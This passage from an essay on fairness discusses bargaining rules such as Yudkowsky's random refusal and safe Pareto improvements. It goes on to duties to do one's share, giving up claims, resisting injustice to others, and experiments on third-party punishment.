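People accept offers of $4 about as often as Yudkowsky's limit allows, but they reject lower offers much more often than it requires. This may be sensible if some responders are too lenient. If every responder accepts $3 70 percent of the time, a proposer who offers it averages $4.90, which is less than the $5 from an even split. But if more than one responder in fourteen accepts it 90 percent of the time, the average rises above $5. The others then have to refuse more often to make up for the lenient ones.

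The method also works in the repeated game. You could accept (9, 14) with a probability slightly below 2/3 and otherwise make no deal. The other player would average slightly less than (2/3 × 14) + (1/3 × 8) = 12, and you would average about 8.7. Similarly, if all three walkers must agree before anyone eats the pie, and Zaire insists on half, Xannon and Yancy could accept with a probability slightly below 2/3. Zaire would then average slightly less than a third of the pie.

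All this depends on how much a refusal hurts the proposer. Rabin's *Bargaining Structure, Fairness, and Efficiency* (1997) describes a game in which the proposer can split $20 equally or keep $18. The other player can't refuse, but can pay 10 cents to reduce the proposer's money by $3. A proposer who cares only about money will keep $18, since the $15 left after retaliation is still more than the $10 from an equal split. Retaliating then destroys $3.10 without deterring the unfair offer. A worker who can annoy an unfair employer but not seriously harm him may be in this position, and if she only wants to discourage unfair offers, she may as well accept.

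Outside options weaken a refusal in a similar way. If Oskar can get 3 coins elsewhere when Nora refuses, then to keep his average under 5 she must accept an offer of 4 with a probability below 2/3, rather than below 5/6. But his outside option may also change what is fair. If they should each get what they could have had anyway and split the rest equally, his fair share is 6.5 coins and hers is 3.5, so an offer of 4 is generous. Nora has to decide whether his outside option should count before she can apply the rule, a problem Gauthier also faced.

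Random refusal works less well when the proposer can make a second offer. Suppose Oskar first offers 1 coin, and Nora accepts about half the time. If he offers 5 whenever she refuses, and she accepts that, he averages (1/2 × 9) + (1/2 × 5) = 7, more than the 5 he would keep by offering 5 first. Samin (2024) defends random refusal in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* and suggests, in reply to a reader, that Nora should reject every early offer and use chance only for the last one. The reader answered that people sometimes improve an offer because they have learned something new, and that Nora can't always tell this from a bargaining tactic. If she ignores all later offers, she will miss some good deals.

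### When two honest people disagree

Random refusal is most wasteful when nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose Oskar and Nora earned the 10 coins together, and each sincerely believes that 6 of them are rightly theirs. Oskar offers Nora 4 and would keep 6. Since she thinks his fair share is 4, she accepts with a probability slightly below 4/6, so about a third of the time they both end up with nothing. The waste is small when the disagreement is small. If she thinks 5 coins each is fair and he offers 4.99, she needs to refuse only about once in 500 times.

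Birkeland and Tungodden, in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, show that disagreement about what is fair can make any deal impossible. If two people's ideas of their own fair shares add up to more than the whole, and both care enough about fairness, every possible division will seem worse than no deal to at least one of them. Two selfish people could always find a division that both prefer to no deal.

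Their paper also reports an experiment in which people earned money by typing and then bargained over the combined earnings. Each person was randomly given a high or low rate of pay per word. All 15 pairs who had typed the same amount at the same rate split the money equally, and only one of them needed more than five rounds of offers. Of the 97 pairs who differed in output or pay, 22 needed more than five rounds. Someone who typed less but had a higher rate can honestly disagree with a faster typist about who should get more.

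Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule in reply to Yudkowsky's 2013 post. Each person says what division they think is fair, then receives the share the other person chose for them. Oskar and Nora each think the other should get 4 coins, so both get 4 and 2 coins go to waste. That is better for Nora than random refusal, which gives her less than 2.7 coins on average and Oskar just under 4. In the repeated game, if you think (12, 12) is fair and the other player thinks (11, 12 2/3) is, you get 11 and the other player gets 12, which is better for both of you than (10, 11).

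Under Armstrong's rule, nobody can gain by exaggerating their own fair share, because what they say affects only the other person. For the same reason, they lose nothing by being mean. Oskar could say that Nora deserves no coins and still get his 4. He could also threaten to say so unless she raises his share, and he would lose nothing by carrying out the threat. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a player who pushes the other's share down also loses something.

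A very small penalty may be enough to discourage this. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) describes a game where each player can give up 1 point to give the other 2, so both get 1 point if they cooperate fully. Each player thinks a fair outcome is 1.1 points for themselves and 0.8 for the other. Armstrong's rule would give both of them 0.8. Suppose each player also takes a tenth of a point off the other's 0.8 for every point by which their own score falls short of 1.1. Each then gets about 0.77, so the penalty lowers each score by only about 0.03 points.

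Some waste may be unavoidable. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) reports a proof that, under a few assumptions, any bargaining system that always reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome (one where nobody could do better without somebody doing worse) sometimes lets people gain by lying. *Ultimatum game* explains that Yudkowsky designed random refusal in response, to waste as little as possible without rewarding people for misrepresenting what they think is fair.

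None of these rules determines what is fair. Yudkowsky supposed that we have some "magical" way to find the fair result. He acknowledged that (12, 12) looks equal only because of how we count the points. If we measured one player's satisfaction in units half the size, the same result would be (24, 12).

An unreasonable person can also follow his rule. If Nora thinks that 9 of the 10 coins are rightly hers, she will accept an even split with a probability below 1/5, so that Oskar averages less than 1 coin. She also averages less than 1 coin, so she has a reason to moderate her demands if most people insist on equal shares. But where custom gives one group 2/3 of every pie, a person in the other group who insists on half loses. If she accepts a third with a probability slightly below 3/4, the other person averages less than half the pie, but she averages less than a quarter instead of the third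 she could have had every time.

### Threats and failed bargains

Samin extends random refusal to threats. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Samin supposes they could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each. A driver who commits to going straight gets 5 if the other swerves, but both lose 100 if they crash. Samin thinks the other driver should respond to this commitment by swerving with about 97 percent probability. The first driver then averages (0.97 × 5) − (0.03 × 100) = 1.85, which is less than the 2 he would get from the coin toss.

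This may deter a driver who knows and understands the policy. If he doesn't, the second driver accepts a 3 percent risk of a crash without deterring anyone. One of Samin's readers also pointed out that the two drivers are in the same position. The second driver wants a policy that doesn't depend on threats, so that nobody will threaten her. The first wants a policy of going straight that doesn't depend on how she responds, so that she will give way. It isn't obvious whose policy should adapt to the other's.

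It also matters whether the other side is really making a threat. A bank that says "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" would repossess it for its own benefit, not just to influence the borrower, so refusing to pay on principle would only lose her the house. Similarly, if a field yields less grain than a farmer thinks she deserves, she should still harvest it, because fields don't respond to incentives.

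Newer work tries to reduce the harm from failed bargains instead of settling what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how people bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) considers two artificial agents that might each commit to demanding 60 percent of something before learning that the other has done the same. They could agree in advance that if bargaining fails, they will simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one.

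In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) describe two computer assistants that have to agree on a meeting time for their clients. The first slot is worth 3 to one client and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both clients get 0. Each assistant can safely offer to fall back on the third slot, because its client would get 1 even if the assistant gave in completely. More generally, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that it is in each side's interest to be willing to settle for the Pareto-optimal outcome that is worst for that side. The proof assumes that the assistants can read each other's programs and that neither expects the other to punish it for being willing to settle.

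In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show how payments can help. In their version of the drivers' game, both drivers get −9 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. One of them can also concede, in which case she gets 0 and the other driver gets 8. Nobody would normally choose this, but it produces the largest total. So the drivers agree to first write down "dare" or "swerve", then make moves and payments that depend on what they wrote. If she writes "swerve" and he writes "dare", she concedes and he pays her 3, leaving him with 5 and her with 3.

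| Choices | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither swerves | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only one swerves (the swerver's result comes first) | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every number in the new game is halfway between the original number and 5, so the players have the same reasons as before to dare or swerve. Both can accept the new game even if each expects the other to swerve.

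This reduces how much people lose by accepting unfairness, but the driver who gives way still gets less than the one who doesn't. People may also demand more when they have less to lose from a failed bargain. DiGiovanni therefore thinks people will agree to such schemes only if agreeing doesn't encourage the other side to raise its demands, and treats the exact form of this condition as an open problem.

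### When others don't do their share

People can also be treated unfairly when others leave them too much of the work. A person's fair share of a shared task is what they would have to do if everyone did their part. When others do less, that person has to decide whether to do more.

In experiments, people often respond to unfairness by doing less. Fehr and Schmidt discuss games in which group members can contribute money to a fund that benefits them all. By the final round, 73 percent contribute nothing. In their model, one selfish member can be enough to make everyone else stop contributing, even if the others care a lot about equality, because nobody wants to pay while someone else doesn't. Stopping may be reasonable when the members themselves bear the loss, but it is harder to defend when the group was supposed to be helping somebody else.

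The legal philosopher Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that even then nobody has to do more than their fair share. Suppose 100 people could prevent a famine in a village by giving 10 coins each, but 50 of them give nothing. On Murphy's view, the other 50 still owe only 10 coins each, although this leaves the village 500 coins short. His argument runs roughly as follows:

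1. Helping people in need is a task that everyone shares, not a separate task for each person.
2. The cost of a shared task should fall fairly on the people who share it.
3. If those who give had to make up for those who don't, their burden would double because other people had done wrong.
4. That would be unfair to them, so morality can't require it.

On Murphy's view, a person who gives 10 coins has done her duty, though giving 20 would be admirable.

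Critics reply with a case in which Petra and Rolf walk past a pond where two children are drowning. Either adult could easily save both, and if they shared the work, each would save one. Rolf walks away, and Petra pulls out one child. If she owes only her fair share, she is now permitted to let the second child drown.

Almost nobody believes that she may. Murphy accepted that his principle permits it, and suggested that we are reacting to the callousness of someone who could watch a child drown, not to a breach of duty. She would certainly be callous, but that doesn't seem to be the only thing wrong. If she asked whether she had to go back into the water, most of us would say yes, and we would be telling her what to do, not assessing her character.

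Murphy's third step is true, since Rolf's behaviour does double Petra's work. But the unfairness is between Petra and Rolf, and the child had no part in it. Petra can blame Rolf for leaving and demand that he pay for her ruined clothes. If she lets the child drown instead, the child suffers for what Rolf did.

This is also why Nora's policy wouldn't suit Petra. When Nora refuses a low offer, Oskar loses his coins, so he has a reason to make a better offer next time. If Petra sometimes refused to save a second child, Rolf would lose nothing unless he happened to care about the child. Murphy's view is more convincing when three people share a flat and take turns washing up. If two of them stop, the third can leave their plates in the sink, because the people who suffer are the ones who didn't do their share.

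The pond example doesn't show that Petra must do everything Rolf leaves undone, however great the burden on her. Suppose twenty children were in icy water, so her fair share was ten. If she were too exhausted to swim safely after saving six, she could stop. If she still had plenty of strength after saving ten, she should go back for the eleventh. How much she must do seems to depend more on the burden of each rescue on her, and on what the child stands to lose, than on how many children Rolf should have saved.

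## Resisting unfairness to others

The third flatmate could also wash everyone's plates and say no more about it. The extra work is hers, so she may put up with it. But a visitor who noticed would have no right to tell the other two to carry on just because he didn't mind.

### Who may give up a claim

A claim belongs to a particular person, which limits who can give it up. If Viktor owes Uma money, Uma can forgive the debt, but her friend Selma can't.

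1. Uma can release Viktor from what he owes her, just as any creditor can forgive a debt.
2. Nobody else can release him unless Uma has given them the authority, or they are responsible for her as a parent is for a child.
3. So if Uma knowingly and freely accepts less than her fair share, she has little to complain about afterwards.
4. If Selma accepts less on Uma's behalf without authority, Uma can still complain.
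5. So even if Selma is willing to accept unfairness to herself, that doesn't entitle her to accept it for Uma.

Suppose Selma and Viktor paint a house together for 100 coins and do equal work. Viktor collects the money and offers Selma 40. She knows her fair share is 50, but she likes Viktor and doesn't need the money, so she takes the 40 and tells him they are even. A month later Viktor paints another house with Uma. Uma has to leave town and asks Selma to collect her share, and Viktor offers 40 again.

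This time Selma can't tell him they are even, unless Uma told her to settle for whatever he offered. She may take the 40 coins, but she should tell him that this is only part of the payment and tell Uma what happened. Uma still has a claim to the other 10.

Viktor might reply that Uma can have 40 as full payment or nothing at all. If the money were Selma's, she could refuse slightly more than one such offer in six, so that Viktor couldn't gain by making them. But following that policy with Uma's money would cost Uma about 7 coins per offer on average, and Uma might lose all 40 when she needed them for rent. So Selma has no right to give up Uma's 10 coins out of generosity or to gamble with Uma's 40 on principle. If she can't reach Uma, she has to guess what Uma would want, and most people would want the 40.

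Giving up one's own claim doesn't always count. Selma hasn't really waived anything if Viktor threatened her or if she believed her work was worth less than his. If her children live on what she earns, part of the loss is theirs. Some claims may be impossible to give up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), most theorists regard consent as void when it would be wrong to give it, and an agreement to become someone's slave creates no obligation even if it is sincere.

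### Aristotle's question

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether anyone can willingly be a victim of injustice. He starts by defining acting unjustly as voluntarily harming someone, knowing whom one is harming and how. But people without self-control voluntarily harm themselves, so by this definition they would be treating themselves unjustly. To avoid this, he suggests adding that the harm must be contrary to the victim's wish. Nobody can then willingly be a victim of injustice, though people can still willingly suffer harm.

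Aristotle's example is Glaucus, a warrior in Homer who exchanged gold armour worth a hundred oxen for bronze armour worth nine. Aristotle says nobody treated Glaucus unjustly, because he gave away what was his. He says the same of modest people who take less than their share, since they may get more of something else, such as honour, and in any case suffer nothing against their wishes.

On this view, Viktor does Selma no injustice when she accepts 40. That seems a little generous to Viktor, because he made the offer before he knew she wouldn't mind. Aristotle's condition is also a problem when people have learned to wish for too little. If the women in Yancy's society sincerely wish to obey the men who sell them, the condition implies that the men do them no injustice. It is safer to say that acceptance removes a complaint only when people know what they could claim and are free to claim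 it.

Aristotle next asks who acts unjustly when someone gets too much, the person who divides the goods or the person who receives them. He answers that the divider always does, because the action begins with the divider, and that the receiver only sometimes does. If Uma had left Selma to divide the 100 coins and Selma gave Viktor 60, Selma would be acting unjustly although she kept nothing. Aristotle adds that people who knowingly make an unjust division are taking too much of something else, such as the gratitude Selma would get from Viktor for giving him Uma's money.

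### From not waiving to acting

Suppose Selma sees Viktor pay 40 coins to Wanda, a stranger who should get 50. If Selma walks on, Wanda still has just as strong a claim against Viktor for the other 10. Selma's silence therefore gives up nothing of Wanda's, and anyone who thinks Selma must speak up needs a further reason.

Rawls thought everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, whether or not they have agreed to. In his view, we must do our share in the just institutions that apply to us, and help to establish just arrangements where there are none, at least when we can do this "with little cost to ourselves". So Selma should give evidence in the court where painters can recover unpaid wages, or help to set one up if there isn't one. It is less clear that the duty requires her to confront Viktor in the street, since a private payment between two people isn't an institution.

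How much someone loses by helping often depends on what other people do. Suppose all 50 shops in a town refuse to serve a minority. The first shopkeeper to serve them may lose most of her other customers. If all 50 change on the same day, angry customers have nowhere else to go, so each shop loses almost nothing. On Rawls's wording, no shopkeeper has to go first, but they may all have a duty to meet and agree to change together.

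Another reason to resist unfairness to others is fair play. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. Rawls called this the duty of fair play. Perhaps Selma usually gets fair pay because earlier painters protested whenever an employer cheated somebody. If so, it seems only fair that she should take a turn. But she would owe this to those painters, not to Wanda.

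Nozick objected that people can't put us under an obligation just by giving us things. In his example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each of the neighbourhood's 365 people a day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. After 138 days, during which you have sometimes enjoyed listening, it is your turn. Nozick thought you surely don't have to give up your day.

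Most defenders of fair play agree with him about the example. George Klosko, its leading defender, replies that the entertainment isn't valuable enough. He thinks people owe their share only if the benefits are worth the effort and practically indispensable, and the benefits and burdens are fairly shared. The philosopher A. John Simmons thinks value isn't enough, because receiving a benefit is different from accepting it, and nobody can refuse a benefit such as national defence. He also suspects that Klosko is really relying on a natural duty to help supply essential goods.

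Protection from cheats is more like national defence than like records played over a loudspeaker, so it could meet Klosko's first two conditions. Under the third, if nobody ever speaks up when employers cheat people like Wanda, she has no duty of fair play to speak up for others. The duty therefore falls mainly on people who already enjoy good protection.

In *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), the American political theorist Judith Shklar argued that people who could prevent a wrong and don't are unjust themselves. She took this idea from Cicero and called such inaction passive injustice. Her examples are citizens who look away from fraud or violence, or quietly accept laws they think unjust. She regarded this as a failure of citizenship, not a lack of kindness. She also thought we are too quick to call something a misfortune when someone could have prevented it.

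Shklar's charge is convincing against a wage inspector who ignores Viktor's accounts, because stopping such things is the inspector's job. It is harder to apply to a passerby. Each of us could do something about so many wrongs that, without some limit on the charge, we would all count as unjust nearly all the time.

People's duties are easier to establish when they contribute to unfairness or profit from it. If Selma keeps Viktor's accounts and records Uma's 40 coins as full payment, she is helping him cheat Uma and should stop. We can explain this without assuming a general duty to fight injustice.

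Suppose instead that Viktor pays Selma 60 coins and Uma 40 for the same work. Selma has done nothing wrong so far, and Aristotle would agree that receiving too much isn't always unjust. But once she knows, she can give Uma 10 coins and still have the 50 she had a claim to, so she can hardly complain about the cost. Some benefits are harder to hand over. If Selma got a job because the employer wouldn't consider Uma, resigning may only give the job to somebody else, so she might do more good by pressing for fairer hiring.

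### A duty to break the law

Philosophers who write about resistance have mostly asked when people may break the law, not when they must. *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (Bertram, 2018) describes the standard view, which comes from Rawls. On this view, civil disobedience is public, nonviolent lawbreaking in a nearly just society that still violates some people's basic liberties. It aims to convince fellow citizens that something is seriously wrong. Participants accept the legal consequences to show that they respect the law in general.

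In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), the philosopher Candice Delmas argues that the usual grounds for obeying the law also support a duty to resist injustice, and sometimes to break the law. If we must support just institutions, we have the same reason to oppose unjust ones. If fair play forbids us to take advantage of other people's cooperation, it also forbids us to go along with a scheme in which some members exploit others. She makes similar arguments from the duty to rescue people in danger and from what members of a political community owe each other.

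Delmas also thinks that uncivil resistance can be justified, including acts that are secret, evasive, offensive or even violent. Secrecy is the easiest of these to defend. Someone who hid a fugitive slave in the 1850s couldn't do it publicly and then accept the legal consequences, because the slave's owner would have found out.

Delmas's book opens with the Freedom Riders, whom the Congress of Racial Equality sent by bus in 1961 to break the segregation laws of the American South. In 1946, the Supreme Court had ruled against segregation in interstate travel. In her account, thirteen riders stopped at Rock Hill to stretch their legs, and twenty white men, some of them members of the Ku Klux Klan, were waiting at the bus station.

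Few people would say that everyone who stayed at home had a duty to get on that bus. Rawls's limit of "little cost" explains why, but it also means the duty to resist is weakest where resistance is most dangerous, which is often where injustice is worst. A higher limit seems right when the injustice is severe. But most people could have done something less dangerous, such as contributing to the riders' bail or refusing to use a segregated waiting room.

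Reviewers have generally welcomed the book. Smith (2019), in *Book Review*, particularly values its attention to when resistance becomes obligatory. Jessup-Little, in a law review notice titled *A Duty to Resist*, finds some of the book's real-life examples oversimplified. This matters because whether people need to use secrecy or force usually depends on the details.

The argument also applies only to people who already accept a duty to obey the law on one of these grounds. Simmons, who doubts that most citizens owe a duty of fair play, can reject the duty to resist for the same reason. And even if we have a duty to oppose an injustice, we still don't know by what means. A vigilante who is wrong about who committed a crime can appeal to justice as sincerely as someone who hides a slave. Requiring the least harmful method that is likely to work would help. This would permit hiding the slave,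 but not burning down the sheriff's house if hiding was enough.

### Whether victims must resist

If people can give up their own claims, it seems that victims may choose whether to resist unfairness, but several philosophers think they sometimes have to resist.

In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), Thomas Hill described a wife who always defers to her husband and believes this is her proper role. He argued that she fails to respect her own moral standing. She doesn't understand that she has rights, unlike a person who knows her rights and gives some up for a good reason. Bernard Boxill added in 1976 that people may need to protest injustice even when protest won't stop it. A person who pretends to be servile for long enough may stop being sure she is pretending, and protest gives her evidence that she still respects herself.

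Carol Hay argues, following Kant, that oppression can damage people's ability to think and choose for themselves, and that they have a duty to protect this ability. She leaves them much freedom in how they do so. When open protest is too dangerous, a woman may fulfill this duty by refusing to believe what others say about women.

Anyone who holds these views has to explain how a person can owe a duty to herself. Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that if I owe something to myself, I can presumably release myself from it, and a duty I can cancel whenever I like hardly binds me. Aristotle was also doubtful, and allowed only that one part of a person's soul might be unjust to another. Hill and Hay can answer that the duty is to respect something in oneself, such as the ability to reason, that no one has the right to give away. People who don't share this Kantian idea may think the deferential wife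 has made a sad mistake but hasn't failed in a duty.

Ashwini Vasanthakumar avoids the puzzle by arguing that victims owe something to one another. They often know things about an injustice that outsiders don't, so they are well placed to warn other victims and tell people who could help. If Uma discovers that Viktor underpays everyone, she should tell the next painter. The objection is that this gives extra work to people who already bear the injustice, much as Murphy complained that generous people have to make up for stingy ones. That is a good reason to ask little of victims, but warning the next painter would take Uma little effort.

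### When one person's acceptance affects others

Selma may also harm other people by accepting poor terms for herself. Suppose Viktor now employs eleven painters, each of whom brings in 100 coins. He has to offer them all the same pay, and he knows the least each would accept. Some would work for 40 coins, and the others insist on 50.

| Painters who would accept 40 | Viktor keeps if he offers 40 | Viktor keeps if he offers 50 |
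|---|---|---|
| 9 | 540 | 550 |
| 10 | 600 | 550 |

As long as Selma and one other painter insist on 50 coins, Viktor does better by paying everyone 50. If Selma becomes willing to take 40, he cuts everyone's pay to 40. Selma meant to give up only 10 coins of her own, but her colleagues lose 140 in total, because nine of them lose 10 each and the last one refuses the work and loses 50.

She hasn't waived their claims, since they can still complain that Viktor underpays them. But she can't defend her choice by saying it concerns nobody else. If all eleven painters were already willing to work for 40, however, she would lose her pay by refusing and change nothing. Her choice would also affect the others less if Viktor could pay each painter a different amount.

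A duty to refuse bad terms would also be hardest on the people who most need the money. It would be better for the painters to agree that none of them will work for less than 50. Viktor would then gain nothing by offering less, and nobody would have to lose pay by turning him down.

### When to hold back

Fighting unfairness on someone else's behalf can make things worse for them. If Selma persuades Viktor's customers to stop hiring him, Uma may lose her job. Selma should first find out what Uma wants, although this is difficult when there are many victims and they disagree.

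The chance of success matters too. Suppose complaining to Viktor would cause Selma as much trouble as losing 5 coins, and has one chance in ten of raising each affected painter's pay by 10 coins. The average gain is 1 coin if only Uma would benefit, which is less than Selma's loss, but 10 coins if ten painters would. Boxill's reason for protesting doesn't depend on success, but it concerns the protester's own self-respect, so it can't justify a hopeless protest that gets Uma sacked.

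Selma may also be wrong about what is fair. Perhaps Viktor bought the ladders and the paint, and 60 coins is a reasonable share for him. She can give him the benefit of the doubt when only her own pay is at stake, but not so readily when Uma's is. She can still begin with steps that do little damage if she is mistaken, such as asking Viktor for his reasons, rather than with a public accusation, which is much harder to take back.

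Someone who obeys an unfair law may help to impose it on others. Rawls nevertheless thought that in a reasonably just society we should normally comply with unjust laws, as long as they aren't too unjust. He argued that we have a duty to support a just constitution, and that no constitution can guarantee that every law will be just. Any workable constitution needs some form of majority rule, and majorities make mistakes through ignorance or self-interest. We couldn't expect others to accept a procedure that always decided in our favour, so we all have to live with some bad decisions.

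Paying a slightly unfair tax doesn't conflict with the rule that nobody may give up another person's claim without authority. If the constitution is just, the legislature has some authority to settle disputes between citizens. Someone who pays the tax is respecting that authority, not deciding for herself that other taxpayers' complaints don't matter. On Rawls's view, she can also keep arguing and voting against the tax, since citizens should obey the majority but judge its decisions for themselves.

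Rawls set limits to this, including the rule about spreading burdens that Mira's town ignored. Another is that nobody has to accept a law that denies basic liberties, their own or anyone else's. Within these limits, he thought citizens have a "duty of civility" not to treat every fault in their institutions as an excuse to disobey, and not to exploit loopholes, because otherwise people would stop trusting one another.

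Rawls also distinguished laws that violate a society's own standards of justice from laws that conform to unjust standards. Yancy's society has laws of the second kind, and reformers there have no shared principle to appeal to. Rawls thought that when a society's principles favour a narrow class, people may have no choice but to oppose those principles in whatever ways "promise some success".

### What bystanders do

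In 2004 the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people will pay to punish unfairness to a stranger. In one experiment, 66 students in Zurich played in groups of three. Player A had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to player B, who had none. Player C had 50 points and could spend them to punish A, who lost 3 points for each point C spent. The players were anonymous to each other and played only once, so a selfish C would never punish.

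About 60 percent of the players in C's position punished A for giving less than half. When A gave nothing, they spent 14 points on average to take 42 from A. That left A with 58 points, still slightly more than the 50 A would have kept after an equal split.

In another experiment, A and B could each keep 10 points or give them to the other, and the experimenters tripled whatever they gave. If one gave and the other didn't, 46 percent of third parties punished the one who kept the points. If neither gave, only 21 percent punished. So people seem to regard selfishness as worse when the other person cooperates.

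Fehr and Fischbacher also compared how much victims and bystanders punished unfairness when player A divided points with player B. For each point by which B's share fell short of half, A lost about 1.4 points when B could punish and about 0.6 when someone from another pair could. People have more moral freedom to overlook unfairness to themselves than to accept it on behalf of others, but these players punished less when somebody else was the victim.

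Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, tried a similar game as part of a study of 1,762 adults in 15 populations. The stake was a day's wage, and the third party received half that. The third party could give up a fifth of this to take 30 percent of the stake from a selfish player. Two-thirds did so when that player gave nothing, but the proportion varied from about 28 percent among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania to over 90 percent among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. People also gave more to strangers in societies where people punished more.

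Third parties might punish because they envy a player who ends up richer than they are. Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand tested this in *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment* (2015) by varying how much money the third parties had. Those with less reported more envy but didn't punish significantly more. Punishment correlated with anger instead.

A more serious problem is that these games make people witness unfairness. Mitsuishi and Kawamura (2024), in *Avoidance of altruistic punishment*, let 810 participants choose between two decks of cards, one of which was more likely to show them an unfair division between two other people. Participants tended to avoid the unfair deck even when they could not punish, and avoided it more when they could punish directly. Yet those who usually avoided it did punish unfair divisions when they had to look at them. Osaka Metropolitan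 University's *Rethinking altruistic punishment* (2025) compares this avoidance to pretending not to notice someone who pushes into a queue. Shklar would probably have called it passive injustice.

Punishment by bystanders may also affect people other than the person punished. Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020) found in *The source of punishment matters* that observers thought unfair divisions were rarer and less acceptable after seeing a third party punish one than after seeing the victim do it. This gives Selma a reason to speak up even if Wanda is willing to do so herself.

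None of this shows whether bystanders have a duty to act. The closest evidence comes from Kamei, Sharma and Walker, who ran experiments in Britain and India in which third parties could punish one another. In Britain, peers often fined those who failed to punish cheats, but the pattern was weaker in India. So some people treat standing by as an offence, but they could be wrong, just as the people who avoided the unfair deck could be wrong to look away.

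The games also didn't let players compensate the victim, which is what a victim would most want. Players could only take money away from the person who had been unfair. When A gave nothing, A and C together lost 56 points on average through punishment, and B still had nothing. If Selma owes Wanda anything, it is presumably help in getting her 10 coins.
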